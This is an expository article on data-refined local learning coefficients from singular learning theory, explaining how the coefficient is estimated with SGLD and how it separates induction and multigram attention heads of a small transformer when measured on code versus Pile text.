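# Data-refined local learning coefficients: measuring a network's complexity on a restricted set of inputs

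## The local learning coefficient and how it is estimated

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures the complexity of a trained neural network. It comes from singular learning theory, the part of mathematical statistics that deals with models in which many different parameter settings give the same predictions. Roughly, it measures how much the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) can vary before the loss, the average error of its predictions, goes up. The more they can vary, the lower the coefficient and the simpler the network. Because the loss is an average over data, the coefficient depends on which data are used. If a network trained on text of every kind is measured only on computer code, the coefficient may be lower, either because the network computes something simple on code or because code leaves many of the weights untested.

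### Volume near a trained network

Let w stand for the full list of a network's d weights, and q for the training distribution, the distribution of data on which the network trained. Given an input x, the network assigns some probability p(y|x, w) to the correct output y. The population loss is the average of the negative logarithm of that probability:

L(w) = −E_q [ log p(y|x, w) ]

In a language model, x is a stretch of text and y is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Nobody can average the loss over all possible text, so in practice researchers use the empirical loss Lₙ(w), which is the same average over n samples.

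Near trained weights this loss is usually degenerate: there are directions in weight space along which it changes little or not at all. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, turned degeneracy into a number by way of volume. Take a local minimum w* of the loss and a small ball of weights around it. For a tolerance ε, let V(ε) be the volume of those weights in the ball whose loss exceeds L(w*) by less than ε. As ε goes to zero,

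V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

and the exponent λ is the LLC at w*. Here c is a constant, and m is a whole number, the multiplicity, which equals 1 in simple cases and otherwise adds a slow correction.

Each halving of the tolerance shrinks the volume by a factor of about 2^λ. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) defines λ this way, as the limit of −log₂[V(ε/2)/V(ε)]. λ is therefore the number of additional bits needed to specify weights whose excess loss is half as large, so a network with a low λ needs little precision in its weights.

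Two examples with a single weight w show where the exponent λ comes from. The loss w² is below ε when |w| < ε^(1/2). This interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2, and halving ε shortens it by a factor of 1.41. For the loss w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4 and the factor is only 1.19. If the loss is a sum of such terms, one for each weight, their λ values add, and a weight with no effect on the loss adds nothing.

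A loss with d independent quadratic directions therefore has λ = d/2. Every regular model has this value, with d equal to its number of weights. A model is regular if different weights always give different predictions and the loss curves upwards in every direction. If the transformer described below were regular, its 3,355,016 weights would give λ = 1,677,508. Neural networks are not regular, and their coefficients can be far lower. Suppose a model predicts w₁w₂x where the right answer is always zero. Its squared error is proportional to (w₁w₂)², which is zero whenever either weight is zero. At w₁ = w₂ = 0 the coefficient is 1/2 (with m = 2), whereas two independent quadratic directions would give 1.

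The coefficient measures how fast the interval shrinks as the tolerance falls, not how steep the loss is. The interval for a loss of 100w² is ten times shorter than for w² at every tolerance, but it shrinks at the same rate, so λ is still 1/2. For this reason, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, advise against picturing a low LLC as a broad basin. Second derivatives, the usual tool for describing the shape of a loss, also miss part of what the LLC measures. At the minimum they are zero both for w⁴, where λ is 1/4, and for a weight that has no effect on the loss, where λ is 0.

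Researchers outside the group that introduced the definition also use it. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) shortens it to V ~ ε^λ. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, gives it in full and likewise equates a small λ with low effective complexity. The exponent is d/2 for a regular model whatever the data, but Lau and colleagues point out that for a singular model it depends on the data distribution. Measuring one network's coefficient on several kinds of data makes sense only because of this dependence.

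### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

No one can measure V(ε) directly in three million dimensions. The estimator of Lau and colleagues works instead by drawing random weights near w* and checking how much higher the loss is there on average. The draws come from a local posterior, a probability distribution over weights that favours low loss and closeness to w*:

p(w) ∝ exp{ −nβ Lₙ(w) − (γ/2) ‖w − w*‖² }

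The estimate is then

λ̂(w*) = nβ [ average of Lₙ(w) under the local posterior − Lₙ(w*) ]

A short calculation shows why this difference in loss is related to a volume. If V(ε) grows as ε^λ, then the volume at an excess loss close to ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1). The posterior multiplies that volume by exp(−nβε). The average excess loss under the resulting density is exactly λ/(nβ), so multiplying it by nβ gives λ. For the single weight with loss w², the posterior (without the γ term) is a Gaussian with variance 1/(2nβ), so the average loss is 1/(2nβ) and the estimate is 1/2, the correct value. The calculation leaves out γ and the logarithmic factor. Lau and colleagues reach the same formula through a longer derivation that uses the free energy, which is the negative logarithm of the total posterior mass near w*. In singular learning theory, the free energy grows with the number of samples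 as nLₙ(w*) + λ log n, so once the first term is known, only λ remains to be estimated.

The estimator has two main settings. The first, nβ, sets how heavily the loss counts. The number of samples n and the "inverse temperature" β enter the posterior only as a product, so nβ acts as an effective dataset size. The typical excess loss of a draw is λ/(nβ), so a larger nβ confines the draws to weights with lower loss and probes the volume at a finer tolerance. The theoretically recommended value is β = 1/log n, which would make nβ about 324,000 for the five million training sequences of the transformer below. Hoogland and colleagues found such large values awkward because they force the sampler to take tiny steps in which the gradient is much larger than the noise. They replaced n with the batch size, 100, which lowers nβ to a little over 20, and Wang and colleagues used 30. Both values are far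 from the limit that defines the LLC, in which the tolerance goes to zero.

The second setting, γ, is the strength of the pull back towards w*. It stands in for the small ball in the definition. Along a direction in which the loss does not change, only this pull keeps the draws near w*, and their standard deviation is 1/√γ. Wang and colleagues use γ = 200, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.07 per weight. If γ is too small, the draws can move to a different minimum with lower loss, so Hoogland and colleagues recommend the smallest γ that prevents this.

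To obtain the draws, all of these authors use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with noise added. The chain starts at w*. At each step the program takes a small random batch of m samples, computes the gradient of the batch loss Lₘ, and updates the weights:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + (η/2) [ −nβ ∇Lₘ(wₜ) + γ (w* − wₜ) ] + noise

The first term in the bracket moves the weights downhill on the loss, and the second moves them back towards w*. Each weight also receives independent Gaussian noise with variance equal to the step size η. With the settings of Wang and colleagues (η = 0.001, nβ = 30, γ = 200), the second term undoes a tenth of the weights' displacement from w* at every step, while the noise shifts each weight by about 0.03. The program records the batch loss at each step, which takes no extra computation because the gradient already requires it. The average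 of these losses over all steps replaces the posterior average in the formula. Wang and colleagues ran four separate chains of 200 draws each and averaged over them. Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 chains of 200 steps, and covering all of training took about 200 hours on one A100 graphics processor.

Chains this short approximate the posterior only roughly (a good approximation takes many passes through the data, according to *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*), and no one knows the true coefficient for transformers. Wang and colleagues therefore trust the order of their estimates more than the values. The definition also requires w* to be a local minimum, but researchers mostly apply the estimator to checkpoints, weights saved in the middle of training, which are hardly ever minima. The estimates are still stable if the pull toward w* is strong enough,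 and Hoogland and colleagues leave the explanation as an open problem.

### The two-layer transformer

Most of the evidence on how the coefficient varies with the data comes from one small language model, which Hoogland and colleagues trained and Wang and colleagues analyzed further. It is a transformer, the architecture behind current large language models, but it has only two layers and lacks the feed-forward blocks that usually sit between attention layers. It takes up to 1,024 tokens as input, from a vocabulary of 5,000, and predicts the next token at every position. Training ran for 50,000 steps of 100 sequences each, or about five billion tokens, on a filtered part of the Pile, a large public collection of text from many sources. Earlier work showed that networks of this kind are about the smallest in which an interesting mechanism for copying from context appears.

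Each layer has eight attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. At each position, a head divides a fixed amount of attention among the current token and the ones before it, giving more to tokens that better match what its weights select for. It then adds a mixture of information from those positions, weighted by attention, to the vector that the network carries for the current token. The sixteen heads are the only parts of this network that can relate one token to another. Each has roughly 33,000 weights, about one per cent of the total. Most of the remaining weights are in the tables that translate tokens into vectors and back.

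Wang and colleagues number the heads by layer and position, starting from zero, and classify them by what they do at the end of training. Heads 0:1 and 0:4 are previous-token heads, which attend to the preceding token. Head 0:5 attends almost entirely to the current token, for reasons that are still unclear. Heads 1:6 and 1:7 are induction heads, which continue a sequence by copying what followed the same token earlier in the text. Induction heads depend on the previous-token heads. Suppose the tokens A B have occurred once and A has just occurred again. A previous-token head has already recorded at B's position that A came before it. At the second A, the induction head uses this record to attend to B and raises the probability that B comes next.

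The remaining eleven are multigram heads, which mainly help to predict memorised token sequences. Some of these sequences are contiguous, like the words of a set phrase. Others have gaps, as in "prevent … from". A closing bracket that matches an earlier opening one is a special case, and head 1:5 handles almost nothing but brackets and quotation marks. To label each head, Wang and colleagues replaced its output with its average, collected the thousand predictions that worsened most, and checked which kind of pattern accounted for the largest share of them. That share can be well under half, so a label names a head's most prominent role and may leave out others. For example, head 0:7 is labelled a bracket-matching head although the automatic check found brackets in only 23 per cent of its cases; inspection by hand found many more.

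The heads acquired these roles during training. Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC of the whole network at checkpoints throughout training, smoothed the curve, and placed a boundary wherever it levelled off, which gave five developmental stages. In LM1 (up to step 900), the network learns which token tends to follow which. By the end of this stage, its predictions are close to the best possible from the current token alone. In LM2 (steps 900 to 6,500), it begins to use the position of tokens and learns common sequences of three and four tokens. The LLC rises during both stages.

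In LM3 (6,500 to 8,500) the LLC falls, which would mean that the network becomes simpler while it is still learning. The two previous-token heads begin to form during this stage. Hoogland and colleagues suspect that the fall is related to interaction between heads but do not claim to have explained it. The induction heads form in LM4 (8,500 to 17,000), and the network becomes markedly better at predicting late tokens than early ones. In a passage from a novel, for example, it predicts the later pieces of the surname Dursley much better once the name has appeared. Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in the network's behavior during LM5, the rest of training.

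The boundaries come from the LLC curve and move somewhat with the amount of smoothing. They are meaningful because separate measurements, of attention patterns and of errors on particular kinds of text, change at about the same times. Networks trained from other random starting points mostly show the same pattern. Hoogland and colleagues found LM1 to LM4 in all five of their runs, but some of Wang and colleagues' additional runs have no stage of falling LLC after LM2, and some end up with one induction head instead of two.

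## Computing the coefficient on a chosen set of inputs

Wang and colleagues extended the LLC in two ways. They replaced the training distribution q in the loss with an evaluation distribution q′, and they froze all the network's weights except those of one component, such as an attention head. In *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, Hoogland described these to Filan as the two immediate refinements that the theory suggests.

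Neither refinement involves further training. Both keep the checkpoint w* from training on q and change only the loss used to evaluate it.

### The definition

The loss on the evaluation distribution has the same form as before:

L′(w) = −E_q′ [ log p(y|x, w) ]

Now divide the weights into a fixed part u and a free part v, so that w = (u, v) and w* = (u*, v*). Let V denote the set of free weights. Hold u at u*, take a small ball B around v*, and let vol(ε) be the volume of those v in B for which L′(u*, v) differs from L′(u*, v*) by less than ε. The weight- and data-refined LLC is

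λ(w*; V, q′) = −lim log₂ [ vol(ε/2) / vol(ε) ]  as ε → 0

It counts bits as before, now for the component's weights and the loss on q′. The other coefficients are special cases:

| Free weights | Data | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| All | q | Ordinary LLC, λ(w*) |
| One component | q | Weight-refined LLC, λ(w*; V) |
| All | q′ | Data-refined LLC, λ(w*; q′) |
| One component | q′ | Weight- and data-refined LLC, λ(w*; V, q′) |

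Like the ordinary LLC, this definition assumes that w* is a local minimum, in this case of the q′ loss with respect to the free weights. Training lowers the loss on q, which doesn't guarantee that this assumption holds, and it may well be false when q′ is very different from q.

A model with two weights illustrates how the coefficients in the table differ. Suppose it outputs w₁ on nine tenths of its inputs and w₂ on the rest, and the right answer is always zero. With squared error, the training loss is 0.9w₁² + 0.1w₂², and the ordinary LLC at the minimum is 1. If only w₁ is free, the weight-refined LLC is 1/2. If both weights are free but q′ contains only the common kind of input, the loss becomes w₁², and the data-refined LLC is also 1/2 because w₂ no longer affects the loss. If only w₂ is free on the same q′, the coefficient is 0 for the same reason.

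In this example the coefficients of the two weights add up to the model's coefficient, but this is not always the case. For the loss (w₁ + w₂)², each weight alone has a coefficient of 1/2, and the pair also has a coefficient of 1/2, because a change in one weight can cancel a change in the other. For (w₁w₂)² at zero, each weight alone has a coefficient of 0, because the other weight is frozen at zero and keeps the product at zero, while the pair has the coefficient of 1/2 given earlier. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, measured components of Pythia-1B, an openly released language model with about a billion weights. For the eight heads of its first layer, the joint estimate was 5.8 per cent below the sum of the separate estimates, so a head's coefficient is not its share of the network's total.

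### The estimator, step by step

To estimate λ(w*; V, q′), Wang and colleagues change the loss in the local posterior and let only v vary:

p(v) ∝ exp{ −nβ L′ₙ(u*, v) − (γ/2) ‖v − v*‖² }

The procedure is then as follows.

1. Choose the evaluation distribution q′ and the free weights V, and start the chain at w*.
2. Draw a batch from q′, then compute and record its loss.
3. Take an SGLD step on that loss. Project the step onto V, which means applying only the part of the update that concerns the free weights and leaving every other weight at its value in u*.
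4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the chosen number of draws, and run several chains.
5. Average the recorded losses, subtract the q′ loss at w*, and multiply by nβ.

The last step has to subtract the loss on q′, because some text is easier to predict than other text for reasons unrelated to how freely the weights can vary. With nβ = 30, if the network's average loss at w* were 1 lower on code than on the training text, subtracting the training loss by mistake would lower the estimate for code by 30.

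Each pair of a component and a dataset needs its own chains, because changing the data changes the gradients and therefore the weights that the chains visit. The size of this effect depends on how much the gradients differ. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) proves a bound on it for two chains that start at the same weights and receive the same noise, one using gradients from q and the other using gradients from an altered distribution. If the network is nearly insensitive to the difference between the distributions in the region where the chains move, the chains stay close together with high probability, provided that the step size meets certain conditions and the batches are large enough.

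### Sampling on one distribution and scoring on another

Data thus enter the estimate twice: in the gradients that steer the sampling, and in the losses that score the sampled weights. Wang and colleagues use q′ for both. It is also possible to sample on q and score on q′, which gives

nβ [ average of L′(w) under the local posterior for q − L′(w*) ]

Call this the cross-scored rise. It answers a different question from either coefficient.

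| Sample on | Score on | Result | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| q | q | Ordinary LLC | How tightly do the training data constrain the weights? |
| q′ | q′ | Data-refined LLC | How tightly do the chosen data constrain the weights? |
| q | q′ | Cross-scored rise | How much does the loss on the chosen data rise under weight changes that hardly raise the training loss? |

The two-weight model shows how far the data-refined LLC and the cross-scored rise can differ. If γ is left out, sampling on the model's training loss gives w₂ nine times the variance of w₁, because only a tenth of the inputs depend on w₂ and the rest depend on w₁. If q′ contains only the common inputs, the data-refined LLC is 1/2 and the cross-scored rise is 1/(2 × 0.9), or about 0.56. If q′ contains only the rare inputs, the data-refined LLC is still 1/2, since a single quadratic weight matters, but the cross-scored rise is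 1/(2 × 0.1) = 5. It would be 500 if the rare inputs made up only a thousandth of the training data. The cross-scored rise therefore does not measure complexity, since it can be high because the chosen inputs depend on weights that the rest of the training data do little to constrain.

Sampling on q reduces compute when there are many datasets to score, because each new dataset requires only forward passes (running the network to obtain its predictions) and no new chains. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) draw weights on the training distribution and score each draw on other data. They use the scores to compute susceptibilities, which are first-order responses to a small change in the data mixture, rather than the average rise, but the reduction in compute is the same. If a training step takes the compute of about three forward passes, scoring one set of draws on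 13 datasets takes about 16 forward passes per draw, compared with 39 for 13 separate sets of chains. The difference is much larger for single tokens. Baker and colleagues scored their draws on roughly 164,000 individual token predictions from each dataset, and running separate chains for each prediction would be infeasible.

### Ways of choosing the evaluation distribution

An evaluation distribution can differ from the training distribution in the inputs it contains, in how often they occur, and in the target outputs.

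| Choice of q′ | Inputs | Frequencies | Targets | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subset of the training data | Some dropped | Same proportions among those kept | Same next tokens | Only the legal opinions in the Pile |
| Another corpus | New texts | Different | The new texts' own next tokens | Short stories from TinyStories |
| Mixture or reweighting | Same, or with some added | Different | Same next tokens | Nine parts Pile text to one part code |
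| Selected token positions | Same texts, fewer predictions | Same proportions among those kept | Same next tokens | Only predictions of closing brackets |
| Relabelling by a model | Same | Same | The other model's predictions | Pile text with targets from a one-layer transformer |

A subset restricts the data by dropping inputs without adding any. The Pile is easy to divide this way because it records the source of each text, and Baker and colleagues prepared 13 such subsets, including patents, court opinions, mathematics problems and e-mails from the company Enron. Restricting by source keeps each text intact, but it can change what usually follows a short context. For example, "court" is more likely to follow "The" in legal opinions than in the Pile as a whole.

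Using another corpus changes more properties of the inputs at once. Wang and colleagues evaluated their transformer on Wikitext (articles from Wikipedia), scientific abstracts, several human languages and several programming languages. They left out languages that do not use the Latin alphabet because the network's small vocabulary represents them poorly. It is not always clear whether a dataset counts as another corpus or as a subset of the training data. The Pile contains code from GitHub, but Wang and colleagues took their code from a separate GitHub collection, so their q′ differs from the GitHub code in the training data in how the compilers selected and cleaned the files.

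Mixtures allow smaller changes. Baker and colleagues use (1 − h)q + hq′ with h = 0.1, which they build by replacing every tenth training sequence with one from the other dataset. If the two datasets are identical, mixing them changes nothing. They prefer a small h because it makes w* more likely to stay close to a minimum. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) takes reweighting to its limit by slightly increasing the weight of a single context together with the token that follows it.

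Even a deliberate change to the data mixture can move the coefficient in an unexpected direction. *Patterning* (2026) measured 15 models that had learned different rules for bracket strings. Some checked whether the brackets nest properly, while others only compared the number of opening and closing brackets. One change to the data, which featured strings that are almost nested, raised the coefficient of the nesting models and left that of the counting models nearly unchanged, as predicted. A second change was predicted to raise the coefficient of the counting models, but it lowered the coefficient of all the models, most of all the nesting ones. The predictions relied on a linear approximation that holds for very small changes, and the actual changes may have been too large.

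One can also keep whole texts and count only some of their predictions. A text of 1,024 tokens contains 1,023 predictions, so this allows a much finer choice than selecting documents. Ji and colleagues gave Pythia-1B strings of nested brackets and scored it only where the next token is a closing bracket. This selection depends on the next token, which the network cannot see. At most of the scored positions an opening bracket would also have been legal, and 77 per cent of the network's errors were opening brackets. If the loss is measured against the actual next tokens, the network could lower it by raising the probability of closing brackets everywhere, so w* would hardly be a minimum. Choosing positions by the preceding text alone, for example all those after the five-hundredth token, avoids this problem.

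Ji and colleagues avoid this problem by relabelling the inputs with the checkpoint's own predicted probabilities. Their loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when the two are identical. The loss at w* is then exactly zero, so w* is a minimum whatever inputs they choose. The resulting coefficient describes how freely the weights can vary without changing the network's predictions, whether or not those predictions are correct.

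Wang and colleagues relabel with a different network, a transformer with one layer. Their loss averages the KL divergence between the one-layer model's predictions and those of the two-layer network on the same contexts:

L(w; M) = average over contexts x of KL( M(x) ‖ p(·|x, w) )

where M(x) is the one-layer model's distribution over next tokens. They chose this form to save computation. If the one-layer model generated the evaluation data itself, it would write the contexts as well, whereas here the contexts remain real text. Using its full distribution also avoids the noise of sampling one token at each position. The KL divergence differs from the usual log loss only by the entropy of M(x), which does not depend on w and cancels when the estimator subtracts the loss at w*. The coefficient then concerns predictions that a one-layer model can make, but w* need not be a minimum, because training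 never asked the two-layer network to imitate the smaller one.

### Information about the patterns in the data

Wang and colleagues interpret the weight-refined LLC as the amount of information a component holds about all the patterns in the training distribution, and the weight- and data-refined LLC as the amount it holds about the patterns that occur in q′. So they expected a head that handles multigrams uncommon in code to have a lower coefficient on code, and an induction head to have a higher one, and their measurements agreed.

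This reading directly implies the expected fall but not the expected rise. If q′ contains only some of the training patterns, a component cannot hold more information about those than about all of them. Wang and colleagues instead attribute the rise to induction patterns being frequent in code, because syntax and variable names repeat. The "information" must then depend on how often a pattern occurs as well as whether it occurs. But in the two-weight model, the exact coefficient of w₂ is 1/2 whether the inputs that use it make up a tenth of the data or all of them.

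In his conversation with Filan, Hoogland proposed a broader use for the coefficient, which is that it could help predict how a network will behave on data unlike its training set. He expects that when a change in the evaluation data qualitatively changes the geometry around the weights, the network also computes differently on those data. He said his group was only beginning this work.

Ji and colleagues found some independent support for this reading. They estimated the coefficient of each of Pythia-1B's 144 components (128 attention heads and 16 feed-forward blocks) on the bracket strings, and separately measured how much the predictions changed when they set each component's output to zero. The component rankings from the two measures had a correlation of 0.64, so components with a higher coefficient on brackets tended to matter more for predicting them. On brackets in natural text, the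 correlation fell to 0.16. The work covers one model and one artificial task, and they had used only the artificial strings to identify which components handle brackets.

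## Attention heads measured on code

To find out which heads specialise in which kinds of text, Wang and colleagues measured the sixteen attention heads of the two-layer transformer on text from the Pile, on which the network trained, and on computer code from CodeParrot, a public collection of files from GitHub. They estimated each head's coefficient on both datasets at checkpoints throughout training. The Pile estimates give each head's weight-refined LLC curve, and the code estimates give its weight- and data-refined LLC curve. Both estimates at a checkpoint use the same weights, so any difference between them comes from the data or from sampling noise.

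### Settings and cost

Wang and colleagues used their usual settings (nβ = 30, γ = 200, a step size of 0.001, and four chains of 200 draws) with no burn-in, so they kept the first draws of each chain, when the weights have barely left w* and the recorded losses are still too low. This makes little difference here. Where the loss is nearly flat, the pull towards w* undoes a tenth of the displacement at every step, so the chain settles within a few dozen steps. It settles faster where the loss is steeper. Even in the nearly flat case, the low early losses reduce the total excess loss by about five draws' worth out of 200, which lowers the estimate by less than three per cent.

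Each head needs 800 SGLD updates per dataset and checkpoint, so sixteen heads on two datasets need 25,600 updates at each checkpoint. An SGLD update takes about as much compute as a training step, and training took 50,000 steps. Measuring all the heads at two checkpoints therefore takes about as much compute as training the network.

### The heads on the Pile

Early in training, the sixteen Pile curves look alike. They diverge as the heads take on different roles, and heads with the same role tend to have curves of similar height and shape. The final estimates range from roughly 20 to 50. A regular model with as many weights as one head would have a coefficient of about 16,500.

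In layer 1, the induction heads and the head that matches brackets end up with low coefficients, while the heads that have memorised many phrases end up with high ones. Wang and colleagues counted the distinct token sequences that each multigram head helps to predict. The squared correlation between these counts and the final coefficients was 0.78 across five heads in layer 0 and 0.81 across six heads in layer 1. The samples are small, but the results fit the interpretation of the coefficient as an amount of information. Copying from context requires one short rule, while each additional memorised phrase requires more weights or more precise ones.

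### The heads on code

For code, Wang and colleagues made two predictions. If V is the set of weights of a head that specialises in multigrams uncommon in code, then

λ(w*; V, GitHub) < λ(w*; V)

and if V is the set of weights of an induction head, then

λ(w*; V, GitHub) > λ(w*; V)

The second prediction is based on the repetition in code. The predictions appear before the results in the published account, which does not document when the authors made them.

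Both predictions held in layer 1, which contains both induction heads. The change reversed the order of the two types. On the Pile, the induction heads had lower coefficients than most multigram heads. On code, randomly changing the multigram heads' weights raised the loss much less than randomly changing the induction heads' weights.

This reversal limits what one can conclude from a single coefficient. An induction head has the same weights on code as on the Pile, and presumably follows much the same copying rule, yet its coefficient is higher on code. The simplicity of its algorithm therefore may not fully explain its low coefficient on the Pile. Wang and colleagues informally explain the difference by suggesting that these heads are more important for predicting code than natural language. Whether the exact coefficient also rises, or only the estimate, is a separate question.

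A multigram head could have a lower coefficient on code because it computes something simpler there or because it does not use many of its weights there. The second explanation is more likely, and the prediction is based on it. Head 1:4, for example, helps to complete phrases from news reports, such as "Associated Press", and verb phrases such as "keep … safe". Head 1:0 helps with prices and with phrases like "years ago". These rarely occur in code, so the weights that store them can change without affecting the loss on it. The estimates alone cannot confirm this explanation. Confirming it would require examining what these heads do when the network processes code, but the published checks on individual heads use training text.

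The first prediction rests on code lacking the patterns that multigram heads specialise in, but this reasoning does not apply to head 1:5, a multigram head that specialises in closing brackets and quotation marks, which are common in code. Its coefficient might therefore fall less than those of the other multigram heads, or even rise. Wang and colleagues describe the result for the multigram heads as a group and do not discuss this head separately. Its response to code could show whether the coefficient depends on a head's specific patterns or only on its broad type.

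The choice of data also limits the conclusion, because code differs from the Pile as a whole in punctuation, vocabulary, layout and amount of repetition, and comparing the two cannot show which of these differences changes a head's coefficient. Evaluating the heads on prose with unusually many repeated names, or on shuffled code, would separate the effects of some of these differences. The study applies only one other data refinement to single heads, relabelling by a one-layer transformer, and uses it to find out how multigram heads in the two layers work together.

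### Two induction heads that differ on code

At the end of training, heads 1:6 and 1:7 have nearly identical coefficients on the Pile. On code, 1:6 is well above 1:7.

Two components of a network can have equal coefficients on a mixture of data and still play different roles. In the two-weight model described earlier, each weight has a coefficient of 1/2 on the training data, but the second weight's coefficient is 0 on the common inputs alone. The two induction heads are a less extreme example, since both matter on code.

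Wang and colleagues concluded that 1:6 probably specialises in the induction patterns that are common in code. They checked this with the test they had used to label the heads, which doesn't involve the coefficient. They replaced each head's output with its average (mean ablation) and examined the 1,000 predictions, from 100,000 samples of training text, that worsened most. The examples for 1:6 tend to involve punctuation, special characters and other structural elements, while those for 1:7 look more like ordinary language.

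This is good evidence because the check has little in common with the original measurement. It alters the head's output, whereas the coefficient comes from altering the head's weights. It also uses the training text, so peculiarities of the CodeParrot files cannot explain the difference.

The comparison is informal, though, because the difference between symbols and prose comes from reading examples. A program also sorted the affected predictions into types. It counted a prediction as an induction pattern only if the next token repeated an earlier continuation and the head attended most strongly to that earlier token. Induction patterns made up about 48 per cent of the cases for both 1:6 and 1:7, so the program did not distinguish between the two heads. Wang and colleagues do not report how many of each head's 1,000 cases involve symbols, but they have released the full collections in a public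 repository, so someone else could easily count them.

The other labels also depend partly on human judgment. The researchers identified the previous-token, current-token and induction heads by their attention, then classified every remaining head as a multigram head. The program recognised phrases with gaps using a preset list, part of which the researchers had compiled by looking through the same affected predictions. The main types are fairly secure because induction and previous-token heads have distinctive attention patterns. The finer descriptions of the multigram heads depend more on what the researchers noticed.

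Wang and colleagues suggest that code may have significantly influenced the development of 1:6. This is plausible because the Pile contains code, but the experiment does not show it. The coefficient and the ablation describe what the head does but cannot identify the training examples that caused it. Punctuation-heavy patterns also occur in web addresses, tables and reference lists. The network was also trained on a filtered part of the Pile, and the paper does not report how much code remained. A direct test would be to train the same network on the Pile without code and see whether one induction head still specialises in symbols.

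### When each induction head formed

The coefficient on code rises to a peak for both induction heads, but the steepest rise and the peak both come several thousand steps later for 1:6 than for 1:7. If these features mark when a head forms, then 1:7 formed first. The gap is a considerable part of LM4, the stage in which induction heads appear, which lasts only 8,500 steps.

Wang and colleagues compared this timing with the in-context learning score, a standard measure of how much a network benefits from context. The score is the average loss on the 500th token of a text minus the average loss on the 50th, so it becomes more negative as the network gets better at using earlier text. With both heads working, either could cause a fall in the score. The researchers therefore mean-ablated one head at a time, so that any remaining ability had to come mostly from the other.

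With either head 1:6 or head 1:7 ablated, the drop in the score coincides with the peak of the other head's coefficient on code. A joint coefficient on code, estimated with the weights of both heads free and everything else fixed, peaks at the end of the drop in the intact network's score.

The agreement supports the order in which the heads formed, since the two measurements could easily have given different orders. It also suggests that the coefficient rises to a peak while a head acquires its function, then levels off or falls once the function is in place. But the researchers matched the curves by their positions on a graph and gave no margin of error for either. The evidence also comes from only one pair of heads in one training run.

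### Grouping the heads by their curves

If the curves reflect what the heads do, the curves alone should be enough to recover the types of heads. To test this, Wang and colleagues joined each head's Pile curve and code curve into one list of numbers, with two entries for every checkpoint. They sorted the eight heads of each layer into groups with four standard clustering algorithms. The first compares curves point by point. The second can stretch them in time before comparing them. The third starts with single heads and merges the most similar groups step by step. The fourth compares only the shapes of the curves, ignoring their height and scale.

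With two groups, three of the four algorithms separated layer 1's two induction heads from its six multigram heads. The fourth, which allows stretching in time, put heads 1:3 and 1:5 with the induction heads. With three groups, all four algorithms gave the induction heads their own group. With four groups, three algorithms also paired 1:3 with 1:5, the two heads that match opening and closing elements (for 1:3, constructions such as "neither … nor"). The same three separated 1:1 and 1:2 from 1:0 and 1:4, but the ablation results do not obviously explain this split.

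In layer 0, all four algorithms divided the heads into the same two groups, with the previous-token and current-token heads in one and the multigram heads in the other. (The accompanying text puts the multigram head 0:0 in the first group, but the published list of group members puts it in the second.) With three groups, two algorithms matched the three head types exactly. The other two kept the previous-token and current-token heads together and split the multigram heads.

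The clustering was not fully automatic, since the researchers chose the number of groups by looking at the curves. Standard scores for clustering quality were of little help, probably because there are only eight curves per layer. The results also depend little on the measurements on code, as the algorithm that compares shapes worked best when it received only the Pile curves. The clustering therefore supports using the coefficient to tell types of heads apart, but it adds little support for the data refinement in particular.

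### Other training runs and a larger model

Wang and colleagues trained the same network three more times from different random starting points and measured the heads in the same way. They used the algorithm that compares shapes to assign each new head to one of the groups from the first run, then checked whether heads with the same function had ended up in the same group.

| Run | Induction heads | Layer 1, two groups | Layer 0, three groups |
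|---|---|---|---|
| Second | One | All eight heads correct | One head wrongly assigned to the current-token group |
| Third | One | All eight heads correct | Four multigram heads wrongly assigned to the current-token group |
| Fourth | Two | All eight heads correct | All eight heads correct |

Sorting the 24 layer-1 heads of the new runs into the groups from the first run identified exactly the four induction heads. In layer 0, 19 of the 24 heads went to the right group. The published text describes the misplaced head in the second run as a previous-token head, but the list of heads for that run shows it as a multigram head, and the only previous-token head is in the right group. In the third run, the current-token head cannot be distinguished from most of the multigram heads.

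Differences between the runs also limit how far the detailed findings can be repeated. The second and third runs have only one induction head each, so there are no two heads to compare on code. The fourth has two, but the researchers do not report whether one of them specialises in code as 1:6 does, or whether the two formed at different times. Head types are thus recognisable across four runs, but the evidence for the specialisation of 1:6 and the staggered formation comes from only one. In all the runs, the coefficients of the multigram heads begin to decrease after LM2, even where the coefficient of the whole network never falls after that stage.

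All of these networks share one small architecture with no feed-forward blocks. The published version of the study adds a brief check on Pythia-70M, an openly released model with about 70 million weights that has them. Wang and colleagues computed the relative difference between each head's coefficients on the Pile and on code, for two neighbouring layers. In the earlier layer, one head's value differed clearly from the others, and separate measurements of attention showed that it was the model's only previous-token head. In the later layer, the heads had formed two groups by the end of training. With one exception, the group with the higher values on code contained the induction heads, which were also identified by a separate measurement of attention.

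This result makes it less likely that induction heads respond to code only in networks without feed-forward blocks. But the check covers one model, uses the same contrast in data, and does not repeat the search for specialisation within the induction heads.

### Comparison with ablation scores

Ablation is the usual way to measure a component's importance, and it takes less compute than sampling, so Wang and colleagues asked whether it would have revealed the same differences between heads. They calculated how much the loss rises when a head's output is replaced by zero, by its average, or by the head's output on a different, randomly chosen text (resampling ablation).

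All three scores pick out several of the same types. The scores of the previous-token heads rise during LM4, when the induction heads that rely on them appear. The score of 1:7 also rises clearly in LM4. The score of the current-token head rises from about the end of LM2, peaks in LM4 and then falls. At the end of training, ranking the heads by resampling score gives nearly the same order as ranking them by coefficient.

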